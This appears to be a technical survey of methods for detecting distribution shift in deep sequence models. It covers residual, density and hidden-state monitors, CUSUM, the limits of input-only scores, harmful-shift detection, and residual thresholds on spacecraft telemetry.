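# Detecting distribution shift in deep sequence models with residual, density and hidden-state monitors

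## Sequence models, regimes and the three things a monitor can watch

A deep sequence model is a neural network that reads data in order and predicts or classifies from what it has read so far. Examples include electricity-demand forecasters, recurrent networks that follow a hospital patient's vital signs, world models that predict the result of a robot's next action, and language models. Training fits the network to one body of data and does not guarantee that it will perform well on data that follow other rules. Distribution shift occurs when the data a model receives in use come from a different probability distribution than the data it was trained on.

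A monitor is a procedure, usually far simpler than the model, that runs beside it and raises an alarm when a shift seems to have happened. It can use the model's prediction errors, the probability of the data, or the model's internal activations.

### From observations to a prediction

Write $x_t$ for the observation at time $t$, which may be a number, a vector of sensor readings or a word. A recurrent network takes in one observation at a time and maintains a vector $h_t$, the hidden state, which it updates by

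$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t).$$

The model applies the same function $f$, with the same trained weights, at every step. In an Elman network, $f$ multiplies the old state and the new observation by weight matrices, adds the two products and a constant, and passes the sum through a squashing function.

*Backward Coherence and Hidden-State Stability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chang, 2026) gives a simple example in which the state is a single number, updated by $h_t = (1 - 1/t)\,h_{t-1} + x_t/t$. Then $h_t$ is exactly the mean of the first $t$ observations. This fixed-size summary loses most of the history, so a series that alternates between 1 and −1 ends up with nearly the same state as a series of zeros.

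Trained networks lose information too, though more selectively. In *When Less Memory Helps*, Park and Yang (2026) trained a small recurrent network on lists of up to 1,024 random key–value pairs, each followed by a request for one value. At the full length, the network recalled 95% of the values when a cue before the list named the requested key, but only 7.5% without the cue. So a hidden state holds what training made useful, and a monitor that reads only the hidden state misses whatever that state leaves out. A transformer instead stores vectors for every earlier position and can use all of them at each step, so its "state" grows with the length of the input.

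A further function turns the state into an output, which for a forecaster is typically a prediction $\hat{x}_{t+1}$ of the next value. Only some models attach a probability to it. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four kinds of forecast: a single value per future step, a set of quantiles, the parameters of a distribution at each step, and sampled paths through the whole future. A network trained with squared error estimates the mean but not the spread. Classical linear autoregression, which predicts the next value as a weighted sum of recent ones, also specifies only a conditional mean until someone adds a distribution for the noise (Chen and Wang, 2026, *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*). Language models, by contrast, ordinarily output a probability for every possible next token.

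### Odd observations and changed rules

A regime is a period during which the data-generating process follows the same statistical rules. An outlier is a rare draw under rules that still hold, while an out-of-distribution input comes from a distribution that training did not cover. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) illustrates the difference with horses. Among them, a Falabella, a very small breed, is an outlier, while a zebra comes from a different distribution. Many papers use these terms interchangeably. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) note in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that in image classification, "out-of-distribution detection" usually means the narrower task of detecting classes that were absent from training.

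A regime change is a lasting change in the rules that generate the data. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) explicitly excludes one-off deviations from the term. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) gives every change a start and an end. The change is abrupt if the two coincide; otherwise, the data drift in one of two ways. Old and new rules may coexist for a while, with the new ones producing a growing share of the observations, or a single set of rules may change continuously from one form to another.

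The kind of shift matters as much as its speed. An input shift changes the distribution of the inputs but not the relation from input to outcome, whereas a concept shift changes that relation. The distinction is less clear in a forecaster than in a classifier, because each observation is the outcome at one step and part of the input at the next.

*Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Park, Chiang and Milani, 2025) uses a heartbeat trace that shows why a monitor needs to distinguish regime changes from anomalies. When a standing person starts to run, their heartbeat shifts to a faster pattern with larger swings, which is a healthy regime change. A burst of arrhythmia during the run is an anomaly, but only relative to the running pattern. The trace mixes features of both regimes during the transition and can look like illness. An arrhythmia that keeps recurring can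 also be mistaken for the start of a new normal regime.

Isolated outliers and a lasting regime shift may produce quite different scores for individual points. *TimeLAVA* (2026), which presents a method for valuing the individual points of a time series, compares a series containing 50 isolated spikes with one whose frequency and amplitude change at the midpoint. The spikes produced a few extreme scores, down to −0.67. The regime shift produced two humps but no extreme scores, with every score between −0.23 and 0.19. An alarm triggered only by a very extreme score would detect the spikes but miss the regime shift.

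Not every regime switch is a distribution shift for the model, either. Chen and Wang describe processes that switch between regimes according to fixed probabilities and can be stationary as a whole. If the training data included many such switches, another one is within the distribution the network was trained on.

### Score, reference period, threshold, alarm

At each step a monitor computes a score that is meant to be larger when the data look less familiar. For models that forecast or reconstruct their input, *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (Alves, Pinho and Gouveia, 2026) defines the score as the dissimilarity between the observation and the model's output, most simply a Euclidean distance.

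The score means little without a reference period, a stretch of data judged to be normal, from which the monitor learns the usual range of scores. The network should not have trained on this data, because errors on training data tend to be too small. The period must also include every regime that counts as normal. Park and colleagues show rainfall from Wabush, in eastern Canada, where a pattern that is rare over the whole record returns every summer. Existing methods label the pattern anomalous because it is rare, and a reference period without a summer would lead to the same mistake.

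The next step is to set a threshold, such as the 99th percentile of the reference scores. With hourly readings, about one normal hour in a hundred will exceed it, or roughly one every four days. The alarm may fire at the first such hour or wait for evidence to accumulate, as in CUSUM, which keeps a running sum of evidence and resets it to zero whenever it would turn negative. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, instead judge the most recent window of inputs as a whole. They worked with image classifiers, not sequence models, and showed that detectors that use little compute and are built for single inputs can miss a shift in the population.

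Researchers most often evaluate a score by its AUROC, the chance that a random shifted case scores higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing scores but a poor guide to how an alarm will perform in use. For example, a monitor that flags every abnormal reading and 1% of normal ones has an AUROC of at least 0.99, but if one reading in a thousand is abnormal, about ten of every eleven alarms are false.

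For a monitor that runs continuously, the false-alarm rate is better measured per unit of time, such as the number of alarms per day while nothing has changed. Its reciprocal is the average run length, the mean time to a false alarm. Detection delay is the time between a change and the alarm it triggers. Cerqueira and colleagues average the delay over detected changes only. Such an average should be reported with the share of missed changes, because otherwise a monitor that catches only the easy changes would look fast.

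Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but increases the delay in detecting a change. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives a simulated example in which the observations are normal with variance 1 and their mean rises from 0 to 0.1 at step 500. The change is not visible in a plot, and a single observation used as the score is barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.53. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raised the alarm 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner, but it would also have raised a false alarm at step 112.

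Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the optimal score for telling one known distribution from another is the likelihood ratio, the probability density of the input under the shifted distribution divided by its density under the normal one. But the builder of a monitor seldom knows what the shifted distribution will be. The ratio also doesn't measure how much the model's predictions suffer, so even the ideal detector would flag harmless changes. Practical scores therefore rely on assumptions about which shifts will occur and matter, and they fall into three families.

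### Residuals, densities and hidden states

A residual monitor scores the size or direction of the prediction error $r_t = x_t - \hat{x}_t$. (This differs from a transformer's "residual stream", which is a path for internal activations.) *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning (2026)* compares fifteen detectors, including one in which a network predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and the agent's action, and the standardised error is the score. Residuals are direct evidence of whether the model still predicts well, but they can be computed only once the outcome is known. That takes one step for a one-step forecast, but may take months for a classifier of patients if its predictions have to be checked against a later diagnosis.

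A density monitor scores how improbable the data are under a fitted probability model, usually as $-\log p$. The probability may come from the sequence model itself, as $p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, or from a separate estimate fitted to reference data. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) describes the separate kind, which uses low estimated density as the anomaly score, and notes that the density can be over states or over transitions between them. This choice matters a great deal because a density over single states contains no information about whether one state plausibly follows another.

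A hidden-state monitor scores the position or movement of $h_t$ without needing the outcome or a probability. A common score for position is the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the mean of the reference states measured in units of their spread in each direction. *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks* (Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto, 2022) scores a network's internal representations by how central each new point is among the reference points, and tracks the scores on control charts, the standard tool of factory quality control. For movement, Chang trains a second network $g$ to recover each state from its successor. The norm $\lVert h_t - g(h_{t+1})\rVert$ then measures how far a transition departs from what $g$ has learned. Any of these scores can rise without the predictions getting worse.

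### A process with three possible changes

One small process is enough to show how differently the families behave. Each observation is a fraction $\varphi$ of the one before it, plus fresh noise:

$$x_t = \varphi\, x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Statisticians call this a first-order autoregression. Choi, Shook and Dubrawski (2026), in *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models*, add a mean parameter to this process and use it to probe large pretrained forecasters. The number $\varphi$ sets how long excursions from zero last. On average, an excursion takes between six and seven steps to shrink by half when $\varphi = 0.9$, and one step when $\varphi = 0.5$.

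If the variance of $x_t$ has settled at $v$, taking variances on both sides gives $v = \varphi^2 v + \sigma^2$, so $v = \sigma^2/(1-\varphi^2)$. Setting $\sigma^2 = 1 - \varphi^2$ keeps $v$ at 1, which gives a noise variance of 0.19 for $\varphi = 0.9$ and 0.75 for $\varphi = 0.5$. The model trains on data from before the change, and its weights then stay fixed.

| Change | $\varphi$ | Noise variance | Single observation | Variance of the step $x_t - x_{t-1}$ |
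|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 → 0.5 | 0.19 → 0.75 | $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ → $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ | 0.2 → 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.75 → 0.19 | $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ → $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ | 1.0 → 0.2 |
| C (adds 1 to every observation) | 0.9 | 0.19 | $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ → $\mathcal{N}(1,1)$ | 0.2 |

Changes A and B leave the distribution of single observations unchanged from the first step. If A occurs at time $t$, the previous value $x_{t-1}$ still follows $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, so $0.5\,x_{t-1}$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 0.25. The independent noise adds variance 0.75, so $x_t$ also follows $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$. For B, the two variances are 0.81 and 0.19, which also sum to 1. A histogram of a million readings from before either change would therefore match one from after it.

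The correlation between neighbouring values equals $\varphi$, so under A it falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and the series changes from wandering smoothly to being jagged. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove the general result that infinitely many joint distributions over a stretch of time share the same distribution at each single step.

Change C, by contrast, shifts the histogram by one standard deviation but leaves the correlation between neighbours and the typical size of a step unchanged. From the second shifted observation onwards, the series follows $x_t = 0.1 + 0.9\,x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, which is the old rule plus a constant of 0.1.

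## Deciding which changes the monitor must catch

Changes A, B and C all alter the same small process, but a monitor that detects one may miss another. Before choosing a score, the monitor's builder has to decide which changes matter and check whether the data the monitor receives can reveal them.

### Inputs, outcomes and dynamics

Write $x$ for what the model reads and $y$ for the outcome it predicts. Their joint distribution splits into two factors:

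$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x).$$

An input shift changes only the distribution of the inputs, while a concept shift changes the distribution of outcomes given the inputs. For a demand forecaster that reads the temperature and the calendar, an unusually cold winter is an input shift. If a new tariff moves household heating into the night, the same temperatures lead to a different hourly demand, which is a concept shift. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) add the mixed case, in which both distributions change, and point out that a monitor without outcomes can detect only input shifts and mixed shifts.

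A change in dynamics is a change in how each observation depends on earlier ones. Whether it is a concept shift or an input shift depends on what the model predicts. For a next-step forecaster, the next observation is the outcome, so a change in dynamics, such as change A or B, is a concept shift. For a classifier that predicts a diagnosis from a day of heart rates, the same change alters the distribution of input windows. It is a pure input shift if the relationship between windows and diagnoses stays the same.

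Changes A and B leave the distribution of single readings the same but alter the distribution of neighbouring pairs, so a monitor that takes pairs as input can detect them. Some monitors are also designed to identify the type of drift, but they too are limited to the observations they receive.

### When the outcome arrives

A next-step forecaster receives each outcome as its next input, so a residual monitor on it uses outcomes without anyone having to label them.

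Longer horizons delay this feedback. *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2024) gives the example of a model that, at step 5, forecasts the values at steps 6, 7 and 8. The value at step 6 allows a check on a third of the forecast, but the full error is available only at step 8. A model that forecasts $H$ steps ahead therefore has a delay of $H$ steps before its full error is available, and the data may keep drifting during that time. *Unmix Drift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for online forecasting under this kind of delayed feedback.

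Classifiers are often harder to monitor because their outcomes do not usually appear in the input stream. If a patient leaves the hospital, the diagnosis that would confirm or refute a prediction may never arrive. The monitor then has only the inputs, and any score computed from them is limited in what it can detect.

### What input-only scores cannot detect

Let $X$ stand for all the inputs a monitor has read, and let $S = T(X)$ be its score. The argument needs three premises.

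The score must depend on the inputs alone. A hidden state qualifies because the update $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$ computes it from the current and earlier inputs. The entropy of a classifier's output, the density of an input window and the disagreement among several fixed models also qualify. A residual does not, because it also depends on the outcome.

The rule $T$ must also stay fixed across the change. If the builder refits the monitor on outcomes that arrived after the change, information about those outcomes gets into the score.

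The last premise is that the inputs have the same joint distribution before and after, which equal histograms of single readings do not guarantee.

Write $P_0$ for probabilities before the change and $P_1$ for probabilities after it. For any threshold $c$,

$$P_1(S > c) = P_1\big(X \in \{x : T(x) > c\}\big) = P_0\big(X \in \{x : T(x) > c\}\big) = P_0(S > c).$$

The outer equalities follow from the definition of the score, and the middle one is the assumption about the inputs. The monitor therefore raises alarms equally often before and after the change, at every threshold. Its AUROC is 0.5, because independent scores from before and after the change have the same distribution, so either is equally likely to be larger, and ties count as half. More data, a larger network or a better score would not change this.

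Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, extends this to cases in which the inputs move a little. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the two joint distributions of the inputs, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event. Then every input-only score satisfies

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \delta),$$

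where balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of normal cases that raise no alarm. With $\delta = 0.1$ no such monitor can exceed 55%. The proof combines two standard facts: the best possible test between two distributions has a balanced accuracy of one half plus half their total variation distance, and applying a fixed function to data cannot increase that distance.

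The $\delta$ in the bound is measured over the whole stretch of inputs, so small shifts add up. If independent readings with variance 1 shift their mean by 0.1, the best possible balanced accuracy is 52% from one reading, 69% from a hundred and 94% from a thousand. This is why CUSUM can detect faint shifts. But if $\delta$ is zero over the whole stretch, accumulating readings doesn't help, and Sanderink notes that the bound applies to CUSUM and any other sequential rule.

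Sanderink doesn't present the impossibility theorem as new, since research on concept drift has long separated changes that show up in the inputs from those that don't. The paper contributes two tests, one for each kind of change. Neither test uses a deep sequence model, but the theorem doesn't depend on the architecture.

In one test, Sanderink trained a network to classify small pictures and a second model to predict the error on each picture, then averaged the predicted errors over each of 95 batches of 10,000 pictures. The batches covered 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise or blur, at five strengths. The average identified the batches on which the classifier's loss had at least roughly doubled, with an AUROC of 0.955. Sanderink then kept one set of clean pictures fixed and shuffled the meanings of the labels in 95 random ways. The classifier's loss ranged from 0.46 to 16.3, but the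 average predicted error did not change, and the AUROC was exactly 0.5. Six published methods for estimating accuracy from confidence or entropy, and a seventh based on disagreement between two models, also fell from an AUROC of at least 0.998 to 0.5. The relabelling result illustrates the theorem but does not test it, because using identical pictures each time guaranteed the outcome.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check in *When to Trust a PFN*, using a transformer that classifies table rows after reading labelled example rows as context. They permuted the classes on ten datasets, which cut accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine of the datasets, the AUROC of their input-only monitor stayed within 0.03 of its no-shift value. On the tenth, it rose from 0.57 to 0.79, which they traced to their sampling procedure having slightly disturbed the inputs as well.

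Sanderink's second test uses real financial data, where nobody controls the type of shift. A model built from gradient-boosted decision trees ranks fewer than 100 US stocks by expected return, and a second tree model predicts how far off each stock's rank will be. These predictions are informative about individual stocks, but their average across all stocks had an AUROC of only about 0.55 for identifying the days when the ranking failed, out of 1,865 trading days. Over the last 84 of those days, the AUROC was 0.75, which Sanderink attributes to a simultaneous shift in the inputs.

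The equity result is weaker evidence for the theorem than it looks, because correlation between stocks also hurts the average. If $N$ scores each have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average pairwise correlation of $\bar\rho$, their mean has variance

$$\sigma^2\left[\frac{1}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)\bar\rho\right].$$

If $\bar\rho = 0.2$, for example, an average over a hundred stocks is about as noisy as an average over five independent ones, and adding more stocks barely reduces the noise. A near-chance AUROC on such data could come from a concept shift, correlated noise or both. The same formula applies to a forecaster that pools scores over many sensors on one road network.

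### Using outcomes before they are complete

A monitor can avoid this limitation if its score depends on outcomes as well as inputs. Sanderink's ranker predicts returns over 20 trading days, so a complete check of one day's ranking takes 20 days. The proposed monitor instead compares the ranking with returns over the first five days, smooths the resulting correlations and feeds them to a CUSUM. It detected breaks in the ranker's performance with an AUROC of 0.796, against 0.714 for a monitor that waited the full 20 days.

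The gap between 0.796 and 0.55 does not measure the gain from using outcomes, because one figure is for lasting breaks and the other for single bad days. The five-day and 20-day outcome monitors can be compared more directly. Of 21 breaks in the development period with no visible input drift beforehand, the five-day monitor detected 10 and the 20-day monitor detected 5, with the same allowance for false alarms. When both detected a break, the five-day monitor did so a median of 25 trading days earlier.

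An input-drift monitor scored only 0.393 on breaks of this type. Sanderink concedes that this comparison is partly circular, since the breaks were chosen for their low drift signal beforehand. The better monitor still missed 11 of the 21 breaks. Access to outcomes removes the theoretical barrier, but noisy outcomes can still hide a real change.

### The size of a shift and its harm

Detecting a change does not settle whether anyone should act on it. Let $r_0(x)$ and $r_1(x)$ be the model's expected loss at input $x$ before and after the change, and let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the densities of the inputs. The change in average loss is

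$$\int r_0(x)\,[p_1(x) - p_0(x)]\,dx \;+\; \int [r_1(x) - r_0(x)]\,p_1(x)\,dx.$$

The left-hand integral is the effect of the input shift. It depends on whether the new inputs fall where the model already performed poorly, not on how far they have moved. A large shift between two equally difficult regions does no harm, and a shift towards easy inputs improves performance. The right-hand integral is the effect of the concept shift, and it can be large even when $p_1 = p_0$.

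Nguyen and colleagues prove a version of this for classification accuracy. Under an input shift, accuracy changes only to the extent that inputs move into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes. On one of their datasets, on adult incomes, 12 of the 15 standard detectors they compared raised an alarm practically every time, even though the model was 9.4 percentage points more accurate on the shifted data than on the original.

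For forecasters there is a further reason why size and harm come apart. Many modern ones use instance normalisation, which rescales each input window by its own mean and standard deviation before the network sees it and reverses the rescaling on the output. Write $\bar{x}$ for the window's mean, $s > 0$ for its standard deviation and $g$ for the network in between. The network receives the rescaled window $z = (x - \bar{x})/s$, and the forecast is

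$$f(x) = \bar{x} + s\,g(z).$$

Now multiply every value in the window by some $a > 0$ and add $b$. The mean becomes $a\bar{x} + b$ and the standard deviation becomes $a\,s$. The network's input becomes

$$\frac{(ax + b) - (a\bar{x} + b)}{a\,s} = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s} = z,$$

which is what it was before. The network therefore returns the same output, and reversing the rescaling gives

$$f(ax + b) = (a\bar{x} + b) + a\,s\,g(z) = a\,[\bar{x} + s\,g(z)] + b = a f(x) + b.$$

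The proof holds for any $g$. If the future values also rise by $b$, the forecast rises by the same amount and the error is unchanged. Change C, which adds 1 to every observation, is therefore harmless once the whole window lies after the change. Until then, the window mixes old and new levels, and the proof does not apply. In a model of exactly this form, the hidden states inside $g$ also do not depend on the window's level or scale.

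Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, proved this property for forecasters and checked it on the released versions of two large pretrained models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM. Doubling a real window doubled Chronos-2's forecast to the last bit. Adding 1,000 to the window changed its error by 0.78%, which they attributed to low-precision arithmetic. TimesFM, which keeps running statistics over segments of the window, deviated by less than two parts in ten million.

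They then asked whether the measured size of a shift predicts how much worse these models perform. Their main measure was the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance readings must move to turn one histogram into the other. It equals 1 for change C and 0 for change A, although A, not C, alters the dynamics. On each of three networks of traffic sensors, they compared weekdays with weekends, peak with off-peak hours, and one group of sensors with a group elsewhere, and measured the change in mean absolute error.

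| Network and shift | Wasserstein-1 | Chronos-2 error | TimesFM error |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA, weekend | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| METR-LA, other sensors | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| METR-LA, off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| PEMS-BAY, other sensors | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| PEMS-BAY, weekend | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| PEMS-BAY, off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| LargeST-SD, weekend | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
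| LargeST-SD, other sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |
| LargeST-SD, off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |

(Distances are comparable only within a network. The first two record speed in miles per hour, the third vehicles per 15 minutes.)

In seven of the nine cases, neither pretrained model got worse. The largest shift on every network was the move to off-peak hours, and the error fell each time. The largest increase in error, 29%, occurred on LargeST-SD weekends, which had the smallest distance on that network. Even a plain historical average beat both pretrained models on those weekends.

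Nine cases is a small sample, and some of the results are fragile. Grouping the sensors differently reduces the seven harmless cases to six. When Bishi and colleagues resampled whole days, the interval for TimesFM's weekend loss ran from −2% to 20%, so only the Chronos-2 failure is clear. The rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.47 with a p-value of 0.20, which doesn't establish a negative relation, and it disappeared once they allowed for some regimes being easier to forecast. A cautious reading is that distance didn't predict harm within these networks. It may be a better predictor across separate datasets. Bishi and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that found a correlation above 0.60 between Wasserstein distance and the loss of pretrained forecasters.

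Normalisation explains how a large distance can be harmless, but not why the weekends were harmful. Measuring the distance on normalised windows, which are what the network receives, did not make it a better predictor. A histogram also discards the order of the readings, so it misses changes in dynamics whatever the scaling. Training experiments suggest that weekend traffic follows patterns that a network can't learn from weekday data. A graph network trained only on weekdays had a weekend error of 29.3 vehicles per 15 minutes, compared with 15.4 for the same network trained on an equally large sample that included weekends.

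Whether a shift is harmful depends on the choice of loss. If traffic and the forecast both halve, absolute error halves too, though the model is no better at forecasting. On LargeST-SD's off-peak hours, Chronos-2's absolute error fell by a third while its relative error rose by 63%. A builder who cares about percentage errors would count that as a failure. Harm also depends on the forecast horizon. Chronos-2's weekend error rose by 51% at the twelfth step, three hours ahead, compared with 29% on average, so a monitor that scores only the earliest steps would have understated this failure.

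### Detecting harmful shift without outcomes

When outcomes are slow or missing, a builder can at best distinguish harmful input shifts from harmless ones. Standard two-sample tests are not designed to do this, and *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises them for ignoring how much a shift affects performance. Several newer methods are designed to make the distinction, but each relies on an assumption about where errors occur.

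Some methods detect harmful shift through disagreement between models. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes one of them, Detectron, which trains a second model, called a critic, to disagree with the deployed model on new, unlabelled data. Detectron reports a harmful shift if the critic disagrees significantly more often than it would on data from the original distribution. The rationale is that when the original data don't determine the answer for an input, the deployed model's prediction is probably a guess. However, that guess may be correct, and the deployed model may also be wrong on inputs where it is hard to train a critic to disagree.

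Nguyen and colleagues adapt this idea in a monitor called CALD. It briefly retrains the model's last layers to answer correctly on a small labelled set of normal data while disagreeing with the model's earlier answers on the new batch. These goals conflict more when the new batch resembles the labelled set, so the loss on that set stays higher for a normal batch than for a shifted one. The monitor records this loss for 50 batches known to be normal and raises an alarm if the loss for a new batch falls below the 5th percentile of those values.

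The CALD experiments used tables and features extracted from images and text, not series. With the better of two base models, CALD detected at least 99% of shifted batches on six of seven harmful datasets. On four of seven harmless datasets it raised no alarm at least 92% of the time, but on two others it nearly always raised a false alarm. A separate run with one base model also required the model's confidence to drop before raising an alarm. This increased the average share of harmless shifts that raised no alarm from 50% to 83%, while detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%. The extra condition works only if the model's confidence stays calibrated under shift, because an overconfident model would suppress true alarms.

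*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) takes a more explicit approach, training a second model to predict the first one's errors. These predictions are usually poor, explaining less than 30% of the variance in the errors, so the method flags inputs whose predicted error is above a cut-off and tracks the share flagged, rather than averaging the predictions. It uses labelled data to choose the cut-off so that most flagged inputs do have large errors.

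The step from flags to errors is short. Let $F$ be the event that the method flags an input and $L$ the event that the true error is large. In use,

$$P_1(L) \;\ge\; P_1(F \text{ and } L) \;=\; P_1(F) - P_1(F \text{ and not } L) \;\ge\; P_1(F) - P_0(F \text{ and not } L).$$

The last inequality is the assumption that false flags are no more common in use than they were on the labelled data. Suppose that 10% of the labelled inputs had large errors and that the method flagged 8% of the inputs, 7% correctly and 1% wrongly. If it later flags 20%, then at least 19% of inputs have large errors, almost double the old rate. The actual test adds margins for sampling error that hold at all times simultaneously, so checking after every observation doesn't inflate the false-alarm rate. The builder can also set a tolerance for increases in the share of large errors that are too small to matter.

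The assumption can fail if a shift brings in many inputs that look difficult but that the model handles well, which causes false alarms. If a concept shift leaves the inputs unchanged, the share of flagged inputs also stays the same, and the monitor misses the growing errors.

In experiments on four tabular datasets with artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of the shifts that the same test detected when given the true errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead detected 67%, with 41% of alarms false. Natural shifts were harder to detect. On US census data, with models trained on one state in 2014 and applied to other states and years, the method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the model still works, and a builder who relies on such a monitor should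 still collect outcomes for at least a sample of cases.

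## Monitoring prediction errors

A residual monitor on a next-step forecaster must combine errors from many sensors and steps into one score. The usual method is to sum the squared errors, which works well for some changes and very badly for others.

### Whitening and residual energy

The builder freezes the trained model, runs it on held-out normal data, and records the residuals $r_t = x_t - \hat{x}_t$. When each observation consists of readings from $D$ sensors, the builder uses these residuals to estimate their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much each sensor's error varies and which errors vary together.

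In use, the monitor whitens each new residual: it subtracts the mean and rescales the result so that, on normal data, every component has variance 1 and no two components are correlated. If $\Sigma = LL^\top$, the whitened residual is $u_t = L^{-1}(r_t - \mu)$. The sum of its squares over a window of $n$ steps is the residual energy,

$$E = \sum_{t=1}^{n} u_t^\top u_t = \sum_{t=1}^{n} (r_t - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (r_t - \mu).$$

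Each term is the squared Mahalanobis distance of one residual from the normal mean.

Whitening matters when sensors' errors are correlated. Suppose two sensors have errors with variance 1 and correlation 0.9. If both readings are one standard deviation too high, the sum of squared errors is 2. The sum is also 2 if one reading is too high and the other too low by the same amount, although that almost never happens on normal data. After whitening, the sum is 1.05 in the first case and 20 in the second.

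On normal data the energy $E$ averages $nD$. If the residuals are also Gaussian and independent over time, $E$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $nD$ degrees of freedom and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2nD}$, which gives a threshold. Real residuals often violate both conditions, so a builder should check the threshold against held-out data.

An early version for deep networks comes from Malhotra, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2016), in *LSTM-based Encoder-Decoder for Multi-sensor Anomaly Detection*. (An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, is a recurrent network with gates that control what its state keeps and drops.) They split the normal data into four parts: one to train the network, one to decide when to stop training and to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, one to help choose the threshold, and one for the final test. They whitened absolute errors, which discards the sign and makes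 a small error that always points the same way much harder to detect.

The network need not be trained on the system it monitors. Anand, Nguyen and Pappas (2026), in *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models*, applied the same procedure to a simulated power grid using TimesFM, a pretrained forecaster that had not been trained on the grid. They estimated the covariance of the forecast errors from a clean stretch of readings, then used a chi-squared test on later errors to decide when to raise an alarm. TimesFM forecasts each sensor separately, so only the covariance matrix captures errors that the sensors share. They aimed to detect tampering, which residual monitors in general can miss because an adversary can keep the residuals within normal limits.

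### Error thresholds on spacecraft telemetry

Spacecraft operators have traditionally relied on alarms that fire when a reading leaves a fixed range. These alarms miss readings that are within range but wrong for the moment, such as one showing a heater running when no command has switched it on. In *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding*, Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues (2018) replaced the fixed range with a forecast. They trained one small LSTM per telemetry channel to predict the next value from the last 250 values and the commands sent to the spacecraft. Their monitor smoothed the absolute errors and compared them with a threshold computed from the errors of the previous 35 hours.

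"Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding" tests a prediction-error monitor on 105 anomalies that engineers had recorded on NASA's SMAP satellite and Curiosity rover. The monitor found 80% of the anomalies, and 87.5% of its alarms were correct. About four in ten of the anomalies were contextual, meaning that the values were abnormal only in relation to those around them. The monitor found 69% of these and 90% of the rest, which a well-set range alarm would probably have caught too.

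That second figure depended on a pruning step that discarded alarms whose peak error was not clearly larger than the errors below it. Without pruning, more than half of the alarms were false. Hundman and colleagues also warn that the test results overstate the monitor's performance, because every stretch of test data contained an anomaly. In a pilot with over 700 SMAP channels and more than a million values a day, false alarms were a major obstacle to adoption.

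A standard test rejected normality for the smoothed errors of every channel. This is partly expected, because the errors are absolute values and cannot be negative, but it also means that a threshold based on the normal distribution would have been wrong.

*European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (2024) nevertheless describes Telemanom, the published code for the method, as arguably the most popular algorithm in the field. The cut-off below which the code ignores errors was far too high for the European data, so the benchmark's developers lowered it from 0.05 to 0.007 by inspecting training errors, a choice they call highly subjective. Many spacecraft still use fixed limits, according to *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026).

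A threshold based on the last 35 hours also adapts to regime changes. If the errors rise and stay high, they soon make up most of the comparison data, and the threshold rises with them. The monitor may report the start of the new regime, but it then treats that regime as normal. Detecting lasting changes therefore requires a fixed reference period.

### Reconstruction error

Some series are hard to forecast even when nothing is wrong. Malhotra and colleagues had data from an engine with a manual control that the operator moved often and unpredictably. Forecast errors on such data are always large. They therefore trained an autoencoder, in which one LSTM compresses a window of readings into a fixed-length vector and another rebuilds the window from that vector. The difference between the window and its reconstruction replaces the forecast error.

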